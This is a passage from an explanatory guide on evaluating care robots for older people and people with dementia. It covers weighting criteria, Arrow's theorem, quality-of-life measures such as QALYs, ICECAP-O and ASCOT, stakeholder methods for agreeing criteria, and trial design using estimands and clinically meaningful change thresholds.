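Suppose each point for staff time stands for one minute freed per day. Another evaluator might award 100 points for 200 minutes instead of 100, which would halve the three robots' staff-time scores to 15, 42.5 and 30. The robots haven't changed, but with equal weights their order reverses: A now leads with 51.7, followed by C with 50 and B with 47.5. Ranking the robots by their worst scores also gives a different winner, B instead of C.

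A weight therefore means nothing unless people know what a point stands for. Doubling the weight on staff time relative to the others would restore the original order. It is better to ask people how they would trade 100 minutes of staff time a day against a described reduction in distress than to ask whether "staff time" or "distress" matters more.

Some evaluators give the best robot in the group 100 on each criterion and the worst 0. If distress and staff time have equal weight, C then scores 52.3 and the other two robots score 50. Adding D to the comparison widens the range of staff-time scores, and A then leads with 57.7 to C's 55.8. The home would therefore buy A instead of C because of D, a robot that nobody should buy. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance.

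Overlapping criteria can have a similar effect. Suppose the home adds agitation as a fourth criterion and gives each robot the same score for it as for distress. If all four criteria have equal weight, A moves from last place to first, largely because the home has counted A's calming effect twice. Fu, Handels and colleagues (2026) warn of a related mistake in *Assessing technologies in dementia care*. Better daily functioning predicts both a higher quality of life and a lower risk of entering a nursing home, so an economist who credits a robot with both effects may count one improvement twice.

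### What Arrow's theorem implies

Sometimes evaluators know only how the robots rank on each criterion. They may know that A is more calming than C, for example, but not by how much. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings also applies here, with criteria in place of voters and robots in place of candidates. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny describe how easily results about voting can be applied to comparing options on several criteria, and vice versa.

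With at least three robots, one might want a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
2. A robot that is ahead of another on every criterion is ahead of it overall.
3. The order of two robots depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion always decides.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. For example, letting the majority of criteria decide between each pair of robots can produce a cycle in which every robot loses to another. Suppose C freed less staff time than A, and better tests showed that C was the safest robot and A the least safe. A would then beat C on distress and staff time, C would beat B on distress and safety, and B would beat A on staff time and safety.

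Giving robots points for their place on each criterion avoids the circle but breaks the third condition. On the original distress and staff-time scores, A, B and C tie if first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Adding D, with places now worth three, two, one and zero points, breaks the tie: A and C get four points and B gets three. Strict priority meets the first three conditions but breaks the fourth, because the top criterion decides whenever two robots score differently on it.

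In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986), Arrow and Raynaud studied the problem of industrial managers who must rank many options by conflicting criteria. They examined the defects of majority methods and wanted a method that allowed intuition and deliberate value judgements but could not easily be swayed by personal bias.

A rule that fails for some rankings may still work well for the ones a home actually has, so the theorem does not mean that every comparison will go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* notes that some critics think it unreasonable to demand all the conditions. The fourth condition is easier to give up for criteria than for voters, because safety can always come first without taking away anyone's vote. But if each criterion stands for a different group's interests, one group may always get its way.

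Scores on fixed, comparable scales avoid the result because they record how far apart the robots are on each criterion. A is 40 points ahead of B on distress and 55 behind on staff time, and a weighted sum can combine those amounts without using any other robot's scores. But somebody has to defend the claim that 40 points on distress are worth more, or less, than 55 on staff time, and better questionnaires cannot settle that question.

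### Could two robots be neither better, worse nor equal?

Under a weighted sum, robot A is always better than robot B, worse than it, or equal to it. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility. Suppose a manager has thought hard about A and B and considers neither better. If they were equal, any improvement in A should make it the better robot. But if A freed one more minute of staff time a day, she might still not prefer it to B. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par" rather than equal.

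Chang also argues that A and B can be compared. A robot of A's type that calms residents only a little would be clearly worse than B. We could improve it in tiny steps until it was as good as A. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny step could turn a robot we can compare with B into one we can't. If no step does that, we can compare A with B too.

One objection is that the manager doesn't know which robot is better. One minute is small compared with her uncertainty, so her not switching doesn't show that the robots aren't equally good. Chang replies that the puzzle can remain even when we know everything relevant. Other philosophers argue that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that A and B are a borderline case. Scores for real robots are so uncertain that ignorance is hard to rule out, so gathering more evidence is a sensible first response. But if the robots really are on a par, more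 evidence won't settle the choice, and the home may have to decide what kind of care it wants to stand for.

A range of acceptable weights can represent this kind of hesitation. Suppose the home would accept any weight p from 50% to 65%. A beats B only when p is above 57.9%, so neither is better throughout the range. One extra minute from A lowers the switching point to 57.4%, which is still within the range.

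### How health and social care combine outcomes

Health economists often combine outcomes into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying years of life by a score for health during those years. The score usually comes from a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. According to *Measuring capability wellbeing in adults at different stages of life*, the EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A score of 1 means perfect health, 0 is equivalent to being dead, and negative scores are for states worse than death.

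If a robot raised a resident's score from 0.50 to 0.55 for two years, it would gain her

(0.55 − 0.50) × 2 = 0.1 QALYs

If it also added €2,000 to the cost of her care, each QALY would cost €20,000. Dutch guidance sets the maximum that society should pay for a QALY at €20,000 to €80,000, depending on how severe the illness is. In an analysis like this, robot A's advantage would appear mainly as QALYs gained from less anxiety, and robot B's mainly as lower staff costs.

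The EQ-5D's five questions don't cover loneliness or dignity. According to *Does the ICECAP-O cover the physical, mental and social functioning*, QALYs based on health alone may lead to poor spending decisions when services for older people aim at broader wellbeing.

ICECAP-O, a questionnaire for people aged 65 and over, draws on Sen's capability approach. It covers attachment (love and friendship), security about the future, role (doing things that make one feel valued), enjoyment and control. Respondents choose one of four levels for each. *The relationship between quality of life, health and care transition* reports that the weights came from a representative sample of older people in Britain. The resulting index runs from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* reports that the Dutch healthcare institute recommends using an ICECAP measure alongside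 the EQ-5D in long-term care.

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, or ASCOT, measures quality of life as it relates to care, including food, cleanliness, safety, social contact and dignity. PSSRU's *Ratings of current and expected SCRQoL by domain (CH4)* (2022) gives care home raters four levels: ideal, no needs, some needs and high needs. In seven of the eight areas, they rate a resident's life twice, once as it is and once as they would expect it to be without services. The gap between the two ratings is the estimated benefit of care. For dignity, they rate only the resident's life as it is.

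Nobody observes the resident without services, so that half of the comparison is a judgement. To learn what a robot adds to existing care, a home would need ASCOT ratings from a trial with a usual-care group. Rand, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies*, found 55 articles that used ASCOT, 15 of them about randomised trials. But few homes will have scores from before the robot arrived. NIHR ARC KSS's *Two steps forward* says that England and Wales have no systematic way of measuring the quality of life of their roughly 280,000 older care-home residents.

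### Have evaluators used these measures for robots?

Robot trials have made limited use of quality-of-life measures such as the EQ-5D, ICECAP-O and ASCOT. None of the quality-of-life results that Kim and Jeon pooled came from these three. The trials used two dementia scales, part of a general health questionnaire and a measure of frailty. The Australian cost analysis of Paro measured benefit in points on an agitation scale, so a manager cannot compare its results with the cost of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) from better physiotherapy.

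*Economic Evaluation of Socially Assistive Devices among the Institutionalized Elderly with Dementia* is an early exception. It used QALYs to assess Hugvie, a human-shaped cushion that people talk through, and Telenoid, a remote-controlled android. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who developed both devices, co-wrote the paper, so an independent team should check the results.

van Dam, Gielissen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care*, set out a more detailed plan for Tessa, a flowerpot-shaped robot that speaks reminders. They aimed to study 30 adults in Dutch disability care, who would begin using the robot after two to five weeks of usual care. A model would then project costs and effects over five years and report the cost of each QALY gained or of each "support moment" from staff avoided.

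Both results would need careful interpretation. Fewer support moments could also mean less conversation, the loss the Sparrows feared cleaning robots would cause. Van Dam and colleagues measure wellbeing separately, which could reveal such a loss, but it would count as a gain in the cost per moment avoided. They also plan to calculate QALYs from ICECAP-A, the version of ICECAP for adults in general. A year of full capability is not the same as a year of perfect health, so the usual price limits for a QALY may not apply.

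Fu and colleagues designed a model for three AI technologies in dementia care, one of them a musical social robot. People in the model move between mild, moderate and severe dementia, and between no formal care, home care and a nursing home. Each combination of severity and care has an average cost and quality of life, which the model adds up over a lifetime. They have not yet run the model with data, and they acknowledge that it leaves out staff burden, fairness, users' autonomy and privacy.

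The ACCOMPANY project used the term "cost-utility analysis" for something quite different. Duclos and Amirabdollahian listed costs and benefits separately for the user, the caregiver and the social system, without QALYs. They estimated that a user who paid €30,000 for the robot and avoided two years of nursing-home fees would save

2 × 20,824 − 30,000 = €11,648

This assumes that the robot keeps the person out of a nursing home for two years. For the companion version of the robot, the listed benefits to the user were greater autonomy and the pleasure of companionship. Neither had a number, so adding up the figures would leave both out.

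### One score or a profile?

A manager has to buy one robot or none, so she has to weigh the criteria against each other. A single score with published weights lets other people challenge that judgement. If she only reads a list of results, she still gives some more weight than others, but nobody can see how much, and she may weigh them differently next time. A single score also helps a government that has to compare robots with hundreds of other services.

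But robot A's total of 66 doesn't show that it scored only 30 for staff time, which might rule it out for a home with one carer on duty at night. A profile would show this because it gives each result separately. Economists call a profile that includes costs a cost-consequence analysis. Chatzikou, Marques and colleagues used this approach to assess an AI coach for older adults in *Cost-Consequences Analysis (CCA) of the Hosmartai Virtual Coach for Continuity of Care*, looking at cognitive performance, mood and quality of life. Van Dam and colleagues planned to use a cost-consequence analysis if their data were too poor for a model.

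A profile can also mislead, because a maker can advertise the best row and leave out the rest. Evaluators can counter this by publishing every row, any required minimums and the range of weights for which each robot has the highest total. They can then calculate a total for a particular buyer whose priorities they know. From the same figures, the home with one carer at night might choose B, and a well-staffed home with many distressed residents might choose A.

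## How can the people affected agree on the criteria?

If a robot's maker or a research team chooses the criteria alone, it may leave out things that matter to residents, relatives or care workers. Researchers can involve these people by designing robots with them, surveying them in several rounds, helping each person set their own goals, or translating their values into technical requirements.

### Designing a robot together

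In co-design, researchers spend time with people who might use a robot and then ask them to help design one. The reasons people give for a design show what they would count as better, although the process does not itself produce criteria.

Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019), in *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, describe six months of work with people caring for relatives with dementia. The researchers attended weekly support groups, interviewed five social workers and wrote everyday scenarios, such as having to stop someone from driving. In one-hour workshops, 13 family caregivers with an average age of 70 discussed a scenario, built a robot from foam shapes and chose cards showing what it would do. Three geriatric nursing students also took part.

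The workshops produced ten designs, five of them meant mainly to relieve the strain of repetition. One woman said her mother asks where they are going more than twenty times in a ten-minute car ride. Another caregiver designed a jukebox robot that would get her and her husband dancing. An evaluator could take criteria from both examples, such as how many repeated questions a caregiver has to answer or how often a couple enjoys something together.

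Kenneth, as the researchers call him, cares for his wife, who has dementia, cancer and diabetes. During a long spell of stomach trouble, she enjoyed only ice lollies and wanted more than ten a day. He imagined a robot that would bring her a few and then refuse, acting as the "bad guy" so that he would not have to argue with her. By his criterion, a robot is better if it spares them the argument. His wife might prefer one that brings another ice lolly, but the researchers only observed people with dementia and did not ask them to design anything.

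Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, studied paid care workers instead. They observed staff during shifts at one American senior-living facility, then asked five of them to sketch a helpful robot and comment on pictures of existing ones. The seven women who took part in all wanted a robot to check on residents, do laundry and clean up spills, but doubted that it should comfort anybody. One said a robot "doesn't have a beating heart". They hoped it would leave them more time to do the comforting themselves.

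The family caregivers wanted almost the opposite in the later stages of dementia, when they hoped a robot would take over some of their conversations with the person and relieve their emotional burden. The difference may be due to their circumstances, since a wife who lives with her husband can't go home at the end of a shift. If an evaluator consulted only one of these groups, the choice of group could determine whether a robot's soothing conversation counted as a benefit or a fault.

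Fieldwork can also change a project's goal. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, by Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, describes a Danish project called SMOOTH, which began with three jobs for a robot: moving laundry and rubbish, guiding residents, and serving water to prevent dehydration. The team observed a care home for 24 hours and held interviews, focus groups and workshops. Dehydration had been a serious problem in German homes, but in this home two care workers looked after five or six residents during the day and knew what each liked to drink. None of the residents drank water. The team changed the third job to serving coffee between meals, so that residents might stay and talk instead of returning to their rooms. Under the original goal, the team could have judged the robot by how many glasses of water it offered, even though the residents did not want water.

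The residents had limited influence, however. The developers had worked out the three jobs with the funder and representatives of the home before the fieldwork began. One resident asked for longer walks with the robot, but the planned machine could not go outdoors, so the team kept to indoor guiding. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the robot seems to have been designed mainly from the staff's point of view, and that starting with the residents might have led to completely different tasks.

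Co-design's main weakness is that its results come from a few people in one place, who often have to imagine the robot. Stegner and Mutlu's participants knew robots only from films and other media, and wanted to meet one. In *Exploratory Research With a Health Consumer Group on Social Robot Use* (Sadler, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a member of an Australian advisory panel warned researchers against using videos to explain social robots to older people and recommended direct interaction instead.

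### Delphi surveys and core outcome sets

A Delphi survey collects opinions from many people over several rounds. Participants answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing how others answered. Health researchers often use Delphi surveys to agree on a core outcome set, the minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a field should measure and report. Researchers can still measure other outcomes, according to *About COMET* by the COMET Initiative, which promotes these sets.

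Reilly, Harding and colleagues (2020), in *What is important to people with dementia living at home?*, developed a core outcome set for non-drug care and support. They drew 170 possible outcomes from interviews, focus groups and a literature review, then condensed them to 54. In the first survey round, 288 people rated each outcome as very important, important or not particularly important. They were 21 people with dementia, 58 relatives or other care partners, 137 health and social care professionals, 60 researchers and 12 policy makers. The researchers read the questions aloud to the people with dementia, and 20 of the 21 also completed the second round.

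An outcome passed if at least 70% of every group rated it very important and fewer than 15% of every group rated it not particularly important. Because the rule applied to each group separately, the 20 people with dementia could block an outcome that all 109 professionals in the second round wanted. If the researchers had pooled all 246 answers from that round, people with dementia would have had 8% of the votes.

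Ten outcomes passed, 20 fell short of 70% in every group, and 24 met the standard in some groups but not others. At a meeting, 21 participants discussed those 24 and added three. The final 13 are:

- good relationships, communicating with others, feeling safe at home, and feeling valued and respected
- enjoyable activities, keeping interested in things, being aware of one's surroundings, and finding one's way around a familiar place
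- being clean and comfortable, not falling, seeing and hearing, keeping one's sense of identity, and having a laugh with other people

This list differs from what researchers usually measure. Nine of the 54 outcomes concerned cognition, and only two of those were included in the final set. In a review cited by Reilly and colleagues, 70% of trials in dementia and mild cognitive impairment reported cognitive outcomes, while 13% measured quality of life. Kim and Jeon's review of robot trials has no separate domain for relationships, falls or feeling respected.

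No core outcome set specifically for care robots seems to exist yet. Researchers have used Delphi surveys to study robots, but for other purposes. Abdi, de Witte and Hawley (2021), in *Exploring the Potential of Emerging Technologies*, asked 21 technology experts which technologies could meet older people's needs. *Strategies for implementing pet robots in care homes and nursing homes* is a protocol for asking experts how homes should introduce robot pets.

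The closest work is *Co‐creating an Outcome Measure for Social Robots in Dementia Care* (Martin, Teng and Robillard, 2025), which describes a questionnaire, then still in development, for people with dementia who use social robots. In ten workshops, 51 people with dementia, care partners and healthcare providers discussed what robots might change. The main themes were emotional wellness, physical health and social interaction. Participants also wanted questions about independence in daily activities, safety and privacy, and they asked for the questionnaire to be short and in plain language.

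For now, evaluators have to borrow core outcome sets from dementia care. COMET's database has 19 dementia-related sets, according to *Making outcome measures matter*. Borrowed sets let people compare a robot with a music group or an extra carer, whereas a robot-specific set would only let them compare robots with each other. But Reilly and colleagues' set covers people living at home, so a care home should first ask its own residents and staff whether the 13 outcomes suit them. It would also have to add effects on carers and concerns specific to robots, such as privacy. Another set, *Standard set of health outcome measures for older persons*, includes carer burden as well as loneliness and autonomy.

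A core outcome set does not specify how much each outcome matters. Even if it includes both falls and enjoyable activities, researchers cannot use it to decide whether a robot that prevents one fall by keeping ten people in their chairs is an improvement.

### Goals for one person at a time

People may want such different things that a common list suits few of them. Goal Attainment Scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 for evaluating community mental health programmes, lets each person have their own goals. The person and an evaluator choose the goals, give each a weight, and describe five levels of success for each in advance. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2. When the agreed period ends, someone scores each goal.

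Suppose that for twelve weeks a care-home resident will have a robot that can accompany her to the lounge and place video calls. She cares twice as much about the trips to the lounge as about the calls.

| Score | Afternoons a week in the lounge (weight 2) | Calls a week with her daughter (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 (her present level) | 0 (her present level) |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
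| +1 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| +2 | 6 or 7 | 4 or more |

The formula for combining the scores is

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

In this formula, x is the score on a goal, w is the goal's weight, and Σ is the sum over all the person's goals. The symbol ρ is the expected correlation between scores on different goals, which evaluators usually set at 0.3. If scores on each goal had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across many people, the expression under the root would be the variance of the weighted total. Dividing the total by the square root of that variance, multiplying by 10 and adding 50 would then give T an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

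After twelve weeks, the resident spends four afternoons a week in the lounge (+1) but calls her daughter only once (−1). Her score is

T = 50 + 10(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / √(0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9) ≈ 54

She started at about 26, so she has made progress, and overall she has done slightly better than expected. If the calls had mattered twice as much to her as the lounge, her score after the same twelve weeks would have been 46, slightly worse than expected.

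These scores are hard to compare between people. A 50 means someone reached the expected level, which may have been ambitious for one resident and easy for another. The score also depends on the number of goals. Scoring +1 on a single goal gives 60, while scoring +1 on each of five equally weighted goals gives about 65. The formula also treats every step as equal, though going from no afternoons in the lounge to one may change a resident's life more than going from five to six.

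Group averages are easier to compare if researchers set everyone's goals before randomly assigning people to a robot or a comparator, because easy and difficult goals are then likely to be spread fairly evenly between the groups. Whoever scores the goals should not know who had the robot. A higher average T in the robot group would then be evidence that the robot helped people get further towards their goals, but not that those goals were equally worthwhile.

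The method's main weakness is that the person helping to set the goals can steer them. A staff member who knows the robot is good at medication reminders may suggest taking tablets on time as a goal, and the robot will then do well on something the resident never cared about. It would be safer to ask the resident what she wants before telling her what the robot can do.

### Turning values into requirements

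Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, brings people's values into the design of technology. Designers work out who could be affected, including people who never use the product, and which values are at stake. They also question and observe those people, and examine how technical features support or hinder those values. They repeat these steps as the design changes.

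The professional engineering body IEEE published a more formal process in 2021 as the standard IEEE 7000. In outline, a team that follows it will:

1. describe the planned system, where people will use it and whom it could affect;
2. identify values by asking about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties;
3. rank the values;
4. turn them into "ethical value requirements", and those into requirements for the system;
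5. design the system to reduce the risk of violating the requirements, and keep a record that links each requirement to a value.

The Danish robot is an example of the problems this process has to handle. Fischer and colleagues discussed it with specialists in philosophy, psychiatry, sociology and design, using a related approach called Integrative Social Robotics. It focuses on the interactions a robot makes possible, involves experts from all the relevant disciplines, and puts ethical values before usefulness.

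The philosophers noticed that residents might find it undignified to get their drinks from the robot that takes out the rubbish. The developers considered a detachable module for drinks. The designer pointed out that a tray at the back makes the robot turn away from the people it is serving. But a tray at the front would partly block the laser scanner the robot uses to navigate. A second scanner would cost about €5,000, so the tray stayed at the back.

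The table shows how these concerns might look as requirements in the style of IEEE 7000. The wording is illustrative.

| Value | What it asks for | Requirement for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Residents decide who enters their rooms | Wait outside unless the resident has agreed |
| Dignity | Drinks and rubbish stay apart | Use a separate module for drinks |
| Sociability | The robot faces the person it serves | Carry the tray at the front |
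| Affordability | Homes can pay for the robot | Use only one laser scanner |

The last two requirements conflict, so the team has to decide which matters more. Fischer and colleagues criticise value sensitive design for not clearly separating ethical values from instrumental ones. That distinction could help here if a low price matters only for what the home can do with the savings. But they admit that their own approach doesn't rank values either, and argue that no formula could, because people discover what matters most in a particular case by working on it together.

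A care home that took no part in choosing the criteria can't judge them unless the team that chose them writes down its reasons. IEEE 7000 helps with this because it calls for a ranking and a record. Its main weakness is that the organisation building the system usually runs the process, so a company could follow every step, listen to the residents and still put cost first.

### Who is missing, and who controls the list?

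None of these studies included people with advanced dementia as full participants. Reilly and colleagues say that their participants had earlier or mid-stage dementia. In the Danish project, a dementia expert recommended a robot that looked like a person or an animal, because even someone with severe dementia would probably recognise one. At a focus group, care workers, relatives and two residents preferred a robot that did not look human. Nobody knows which design someone with severe dementia would prefer. Researchers could show such a person both designs and observe whether she reaches for, ignores or pushes away each one. If a relative or carer sets goals for her, the researchers should report them as the relative's or carer's view of her interests.

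Care workers can be missing even when a study seems to include them. Reilly and colleagues put all health and social care professionals into one group, so an outcome could pass without a majority of care assistants supporting it. Panels for care-home outcome sets also tend to contain few people with direct experience as residents or relatives:

- In *Core outcome set for studies evaluating interventions to prevent or treat delirium*, 121 of 169 participants were healthcare professionals, and 24 were relatives or people who had experienced delirium.
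- In *Development of a core outcome set for the evaluation of interventions*, which concerned preventing COVID-19 in care homes, seven of 70 had personal experience of care homes.
- In *Development of a core outcome set for effectiveness trials*, which concerned prescribing, the 19 panellists were the project's own management team, though this included public representatives.

A low-paid worker may have no free time for a workshop, and may not want to tell her manager that the new robot makes her job worse. Stegner and Mutlu paid care workers $40 an hour for interviews. Sadler and colleagues interviewed panel members one at a time so that each could speak freely. A Delphi survey that counted care assistants as a separate group would also help, since their answers would be anonymous and managers could not outvote them.

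Recruitment can exclude people in less obvious ways. Moharana and colleagues worked mainly through support groups, which Latinx caregivers tended not to join. The caregivers who did attend could do so only when someone else could look after their relative.

The researchers also have power, because they decide what goes on the list. Participants in Reilly and colleagues' survey proposed 97 further outcomes. Three members of the team reviewed them and added none, because they judged each one to be a process, something else that wasn't an outcome, or too similar to one of the existing 54. That may have been reasonable in most cases, but the line between a process and an outcome is debatable. Having the same carer every morning looks like a process to a researcher, but it may be the outcome a resident wants.

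### When agreement hides disagreement

One objection to all these methods is that people can appear to agree when they are only giving way to others. In the second round of Reilly and colleagues' survey, nearly two-thirds of the reasons professionals gave for changing a score were that they wanted to align it with the views of people with dementia. They may have learned something from those views, or they may have been polite. Even if they were only polite, the survey gave more influence to people whom earlier exercises had neglected. One of those exercises, listed in *A Core Outcome Set for Nonpharmacological Community-Based Interventions*, had consulted 131 professionals and five carers online.

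The voting rule can also hide dissent. At the final meeting, an outcome needed support from 70% of all participants, or 15 of the 21, with no separate threshold for each group. Only six people attended as people living with dementia, so the other 15, one of whom also had dementia, could have added an outcome without them. In the earlier survey, only 50% of people with dementia had rated feeling valued and respected very important, and 60% had rated finding one's way around very important. The meeting added both outcomes. The discussion may have changed their minds, but both outcomes could have passed even if it had not.

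People may also agree on words they understand differently. Integrative Social Robotics includes the principle that social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot. The Danish robot seems to break this rule, since care workers already fetch laundry and guide residents. But Fischer and colleagues suggest that "cannot" might include a shortage of staff, which 73% of Danish municipalities reported. A care worker who fears for her job and a manager who can't fill a vacancy could both accept the principle and still disagree about which robots it allows.

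The objection is a good reason to distrust a bare list of agreed criteria, but the methods are still useful because people can agree on what to measure without agreeing on how to weigh it. A resident who wants to walk alone and a daughter who fears a fall can both accept that a trial should count solo walks and falls, even if they never agree on how many walks are worth one fall. An evaluator could therefore include any outcome that one affected group considers essential. Reilly and colleagues used a stricter rule and left out 21 outcomes that had met the standard in at least one group. They had a practical reason to keep the set short, since every extra outcome means more questions for people who may tire easily. But a robot trial can add a few of the omitted outcomes where they matter most to the people taking part.

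If the groups can't agree, evaluators should publish the disagreement along with the list of criteria. They should report who took part and who did not, how each group rated every outcome, including the rejected ones, and the dissenters' reasons. If a word such as "safety" meant different things to different groups, evaluators should make each meaning a separate criterion. They can then judge the robot separately by each group's criteria and show whether weighting the criteria differently would change the result.

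For Kenneth's robot, that might mean reporting both that he and his wife argued less about food and that she had fewer of the ice lollies she loved. Somebody still has to decide whether to keep the robot, and they should say whose criteria they followed so that nobody mistakes the decision for an agreement.

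## How is an agreed goal turned into a test the robot can fail?

Residents, relatives and staff might all accept the goal of "less evening agitation for residents with dementia". It is not yet a test, because the robot's maker could claim success, or a critic could claim failure, on the basis of a single evening.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends defining the criteria before choosing where to test a robot or who will judge it. Otherwise, the easiest setting or judge to obtain may determine what evaluators measure. In a laboratory with a simulator and no residents, evaluators can count how often a robot reaches a chair, but they cannot find out whether a person in the chair would become calmer.

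Suppose a group of care homes follows this advice. It is considering a robot that rolls up to residents after their evening meal, talks to them and plays music they know. (The robot, the trial and its results are all invented.)

### Stating the effect exactly

The homes begin by writing an estimand, an exact statement of the effect they want to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, sets out what an estimand should include. The guideline concerns medicines, but its principles apply whenever someone estimates the effect of a treatment. For the robot, the parts could be:

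- the population: residents with dementia who were agitated on at least four of the 14 evenings before the trial
- the conditions compared: usual care plus the offer of a half-hour robot visit every evening, and usual care alone
- the outcome variable: how much each resident's evening agitation score falls over 12 weeks
- the handling of events such as refusals and breakdowns
- the summary figure: the average fall in the robot group minus the average fall in the usual-care group

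On the full Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI), staff rate how often a resident has shown each of 29 behaviours in the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). The ratings cover the whole day, so unchanged mornings could hide calmer evenings. The homes therefore ask evening staff to rate the same behaviours for the hours from 5 to 9 pm only.

The guideline defines "intercurrent events" as events that happen after treatment starts and affect what a score means or whether it exists. It does not treat them as flaws in a trial, because they also happen in ordinary use. Residents will still refuse robots, and robots will still break down, after a home has bought them. The guideline describes five strategies for handling such events, each of which answers a different question.

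| Strategy | Example in the robot trial | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use a resident's score even if she refused the robot | What does offering the robot achieve? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the score she would have had if the robot had not broken down | What would a more reliable robot achieve? |
| Composite variable | Count a resident who starts a new sedative as not improved | Do residents become calmer without extra drugs? |
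| While on treatment | Use a resident's scores up to her death | How agitated were residents while they lived? |
| Principal stratum | Compare residents who would use the robot if offered it, in both groups | What does the robot do for willing users? |

The homes are deciding whether to buy the robot and would have to deal with refusals and breakdowns if they did, so they use the treatment policy strategy for both. A developer who knows how to fix the breakdowns might prefer the hypothetical strategy, but would have to justify assuming that the fix works.

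If staff give more sedatives to the usual-care group, the two groups may look equally calm because one is more heavily drugged. The homes therefore count any resident who starts a new sedative as not improved, and report how many in each group started one. For residents who die, they use the scores from before death and report the number of deaths.

A questionnaire that a nurse forgets to fill in is missing data, not an intercurrent event. The homes should still record why each score is missing. ICH notes that "loss to follow-up" may really mean that someone stopped the treatment because it was not working.

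### Counting everyone or only users

Suppose the homes offer the robot to 100 residents. Seventy use it and improve by an average of 6 points, while 30 refuse it and do not improve. The usual-care group, also 100 residents, improves by an average of 2 points. If the homes count everyone to whom they offered the robot, its advantage is

(70 × 6 + 30 × 0) / 100 − 2 = 2.2 points

If they count only the users, it is

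6 − 2 = 4 points

If 3 points is the smallest difference that matters, the robot falls short when everyone counts and passes when only users do.

Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to is called an intention-to-treat analysis. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* explains that it estimates the effect of offering an intervention. That suits a manager who cannot make residents accept a robot. But *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* points out that the analysis can misrepresent what a treatment does for people who receive it. A daughter who knows her mother would enjoy the robot has good reason to ask how it affects the people who use it.

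However, the figure of 4 is not a reliable answer to her question, because it compares people who chose to use the robot with everyone in usual care, including those who would have refused it. Refusers may be sicker or more suspicious of strangers, and less likely to improve with or without a robot. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* warns that comparisons restricted to people who follow the protocol are prone to this kind of selection bias.

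It would be fairer to compare the 70 users with the people in usual care who would have used the robot if offered it. Nobody can identify them individually, but if the homes assigned residents at random, there should be about 70 of them. Suppose also that being offered the robot makes no difference to people who refuse it. The 30 would-be refusers in usual care then improved by 0 as well, so the other 70 must account for the group's whole improvement. On average, each of those 70 improved by

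2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.9 points

The robot's effect on willing users is therefore about 6 − 2.9 = 3.1 points, which only just passes.

The users-only figure of 4 would be correct if the people in usual care who would have used the robot had improved by only 2 points. But the usual-care group improved by 2 points on average, so those who would have refused the robot would also have improved by 2. The refusers in the robot group did not improve, so being offered the robot would have reduced their improvement by 2 points. That could happen if a machine approaching them every evening upset them, but it would not be a good reason to buy the robot.

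The homes make 2.2 their main result and report 3.1 alongside it. If they could find out within a few days who will refuse, and send the robot only to willing residents, 3.1 would be more useful.

### What is the smallest difference that matters?

No standard method exists for choosing a threshold such as 3 points. In *Three approaches to determining clinically meaningful benefit on the Cohen‐Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, Liu, Ivenso and colleagues (2025) combined three methods. They compared changes in CMAI scores with clinicians' and carers' overall judgements of the same patients, calculated half the standard deviation of the scores (a common rule of thumb), and asked dementia experts about written cases.

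Over periods of up to a month, a one-step improvement in overall severity corresponded to a fall of about 4 points. Over one to three months, the scores of patients judged "minimally improved" fell by about 11 points, and half the standard deviation was between 8 and 11 points. The 4-point figure is uncertain because, when carers did the rating, the fall in scores for patients who improved by one step did not differ significantly from the change for patients rated as unchanged.

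The experts' answers suggest that no single number of points can serve as the threshold in every case. On average, 83% considered a 4-point fall noticeable, but only 62% considered a 6-point fall noticeable, apparently because the cases involved different behaviours. Among experts who noticed a change, between 82% and 94%, depending on the case, thought it worthwhile if it also slightly reduced distress or disruption for staff or carers. Only 27% to 62% thought it worthwhile if it made no difference to staff or carers. The homes could reasonably care about both effects, but they should measure staff workload separately so that it does not influence their estimate of how much calm matters to residents.

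Other researchers have reached quite different thresholds. Meunier, Creel and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a clinically meaningful within-patient change threshold for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, set theirs at 20 points. Smith, Talon and colleagues (2025), in *Physician and professional caregiver perspectives on meaningful change in agitation behaviors*, interviewed doctors and professional carers. Of the 26 who judged a 5-point fall, 15 called it meaningful. Everyone who judged a fall of 14 points or more called it meaningful, though none of the interviewees used the CMAI in their own practice. Employees of Lundbeck and Otsuka, which developed the agitation drug brexpiprazole, co-wrote both papers.

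Meunier and colleagues' threshold applies to change in one patient, not directly to a difference between group averages. An average advantage of 4 points could mean that everyone improved by 4 points more, or that one resident in five improved by 20 points more and the rest gained nothing. The homes should therefore also report how many residents improved enough to matter to one person.

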